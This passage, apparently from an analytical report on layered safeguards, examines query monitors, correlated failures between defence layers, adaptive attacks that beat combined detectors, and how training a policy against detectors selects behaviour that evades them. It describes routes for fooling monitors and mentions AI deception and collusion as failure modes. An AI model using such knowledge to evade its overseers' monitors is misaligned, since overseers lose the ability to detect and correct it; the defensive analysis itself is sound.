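| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| Faces | Square | 0% | 14% | 96% | 211 |

Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries would cost only $1 to $18 at online services' prices. The 0% success rate of ordinary attacks against Blacklight was correct, but it was little evidence of how well Blacklight would stop attackers who respond to rejections.

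Newer monitors try to fix this. *AdvQDet* (2024) notes that an adaptive attack had bypassed earlier monitors and presents a new one, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) looks at a query's whole history rather than comparing it with one earlier query at a time. The trade-off between detection and false alarms is harder to fix. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses it and derives upper bounds on the detection rates of such monitors. Harmless customers also submit similar images, such as stills from a security camera, an example given in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

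A query monitor cannot detect a search that an attacker runs on their own copy of the detector. Monitoring is therefore most useful where a good copy is hard to make, and the evidence so far suggests that it should be relied on only to delay attacks.

### Layers that fail on the same inputs

If two safeguards miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of dangerous inputs, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

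$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \text{where } \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

The table gives the result for two layers that each miss 10%.

| Correlation | Share missed by both | Inputs that pass, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uncorrelated) | 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32,500 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 100,000 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer still stops almost half of what the first one misses. If the layers were independent, it would stop 90%.

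Yang measured such correlations on 560 actions that a safeguard ought to block. A text-pattern filter missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But two language models that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2% instead of the expected 1.1%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses.

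The excess joint misses may occur because two language models work in similar ways. Some cases may also just be hard for both models, which accounts for 32% to 62% of the excess, depending on the method of calculation. Whatever the cause, a second layer of a different kind was more useful than one of the same kind.

A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other defences. When Yang gave the filter extra rules for cloud computing, its miss rate fell by a fifth, but it caught no additional actions that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, but it caught two or three that each group of judges had failed to stop, if actions passed to a human count as not stopped. So a novelty detector may be worth adding even if it is weak, or redundant even if it is strong.

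### Attacks on all the layers at once

The 1% and 5.5% figures don't apply to an attacker who optimises against both layers. They are averages over inputs that weren't selected to pass both, and the attacker needs only one of the 10,000 or 55,000 that do. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that probabilistic reasoning about reliability still applies to security. That seems right, but the relevant probability is the chance that the attacker's search succeeds, which tests on ordinary inputs don't measure. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, likewise conclude that measuring layers separately doesn't predict the result of an attack on all of them at once.

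He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combinations of defences against adversarial examples, with full knowledge of each. They measured how hard each combination was to fool by the average Euclidean length of the change to the image.

The first combination compares the classifier's predictions for the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Its designers chose the two alterations to complement each other, since reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. On MNIST digits, an attack needed an average change of 1.38 without a defence, 3.86 against colour reduction alone and 4.76 against the combination. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed a smaller change against the combination (0.60) than against colour reduction alone (0.95).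 An input that beats the combination should nearly always beat colour reduction too, so the attack on colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

The second combination, a general classifier with many specialists, increased the change an attacker needed to make on MNIST by 81%, to 2.50. For the third, He and colleagues combined three detectors that were not designed to work together, and rejected an input if any of them flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, which was still imperceptible.

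They also tested how often an image designed to fool one of these three detectors fools another. Two are classifiers trained on adversarial examples, one using the image and the other using the network's inner layers. The third estimates the density of the features, as many novelty detectors do.

| Attack designed for | Fools image classifier | Fools inner-layer classifier | Fools density detector |
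|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer classifier | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

If an attacker knows only about the density detector, adding either of the other two stops about 80% of the attacks. Adding the density detector to one of the other two stops only 4% to 8%. Once the attacker knows about all three, the only remaining benefit is that the attacker has to change the input slightly more.

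These results come from early defences and small images, so they don't prove that every combination fails. A combination should do better if one layer checks something that the attacker can't alter. Urbina and colleagues found pairs of closely related signals in recordings from a large water facility. Predicting the paired signals together limited the deviation an attacker could hide more than predicting each one separately, as long as the attacker controlled only one of them.

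Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about AI safety methods. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compare seven methods with seven conditions that might make them fail. The three methods that are easiest to use with current training, including training on human ratings, share almost all of their weaknesses. Six of the seven methods can fail if a system generalises from its training in a dangerous way.

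Their judgements come from argument rather than experiments, and they call the analysis exploratory. It also isn't fully consistent, since the summary table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion between AI systems, while the text says it may be prone to both. They leave out monitoring and methods for handling unfamiliar inputs, though they consider these promising additions because such methods work differently from the ones analysed. A novelty detector might warn that a system has entered a situation where its training is a poor guide. But if the detector relies on features from the same network, feature collapse can make the detector and the system fail at once.

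### What the detector can make worse

People may pay less attention once they have a detector. Suppose inspectors notice half of all dangerous inputs when working alone, but only 20% of the ones a detector lets through when they rely on it. If the detector catches 80% of accidental dangers and no attacks, adding it cuts the share of accidents missed from 50% to 16% but raises the share of attacks missed from 50% to 80%. The detector is then worthwhile only if accidents make up at least 47% of the potential damage. This effect is separate from alert fatigue, because it can occur even if the detector rarely raises an alarm.

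Each added layer also produces more false alarms. If two layers each flag 5% of harmless inputs, together they flag 9.75% if their errors are independent, and 7.4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Making the layers more diverse, which helps them catch more dangers, therefore also tends to produce more false alarms.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. In earlier work by some of Urbina's colleagues, a control system that detected an attack on its sensors ignored their readings and relied on predictions instead. The researchers mainly wanted to ensure that a false alarm would never drive the plant into an unsafe state. A detector whose false alarms are safe in this way can have a lower threshold than one whose alarms shut the plant down.

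A detector also gives attackers something new to target. They can flood it with decoys, or alter someone else's harmless input so that the detector blocks it. If a monitor compares queries from all accounts, an attacker who can guess what a customer will submit could submit near copies first, causing the monitor to reject the customer's queries. The attacker might, for example, copy pictures from a shop's public catalogue.

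### A camera, an intruder and a trained policy

A novelty detector that attackers can fool can still help when a car's camera encounters freezing fog that was missing from its training data. Nobody chose the fog to fool the detector, so its detection rate on similar weather is a reasonable guide to how well it will work. The benefit depends on what the car does after an alarm. A second camera will probably struggle in the same fog, but radar may still work. Someone could put up an altered sign that evades the detector, but the car is then no worse off than it would be without a detector, unless its designers left out other protection because they trusted the detector.

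An intruder copying customer records has to work slowly to evade the detector. The detector with a fixed baseline is worth keeping if the intruder wants the whole database, since it limits them to about 1,050 extra records a year. A detector that keeps learning gives much less protection, because the $\nu/(1-\nu)$ limit on how far an attacker can shift it is high when the attacker supplies much of the account's data. If the intruder wants only one record, the company needs a different safeguard, such as a second person's approval.

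The case for the detector is weakest when developers train a policy against it. Training selects behaviour that raises no alarms, so the detector's results on accidental inputs don't show how well it will work here. Evasion still takes effort, but the training run supplies that effort, so the difficulty isn't a deterrent. If the developers penalise alarms from every safeguard, training searches for behaviour that gets past all of them at once. The developers may also mistake the lack of alarms for safety.

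Developers can avoid some of this by keeping one detector out of training and out of every decision about which policy to keep. Its alarms will still be informative if behaviour that evades the other detectors doesn't also evade this one. Among He and colleagues' three detectors, the share of attacks on one detector that also evaded another ranged from 18% to 96%, so developers would have to measure this overlap for their own detectors. They could do this by having people label a sample of the policy's actions, for example.
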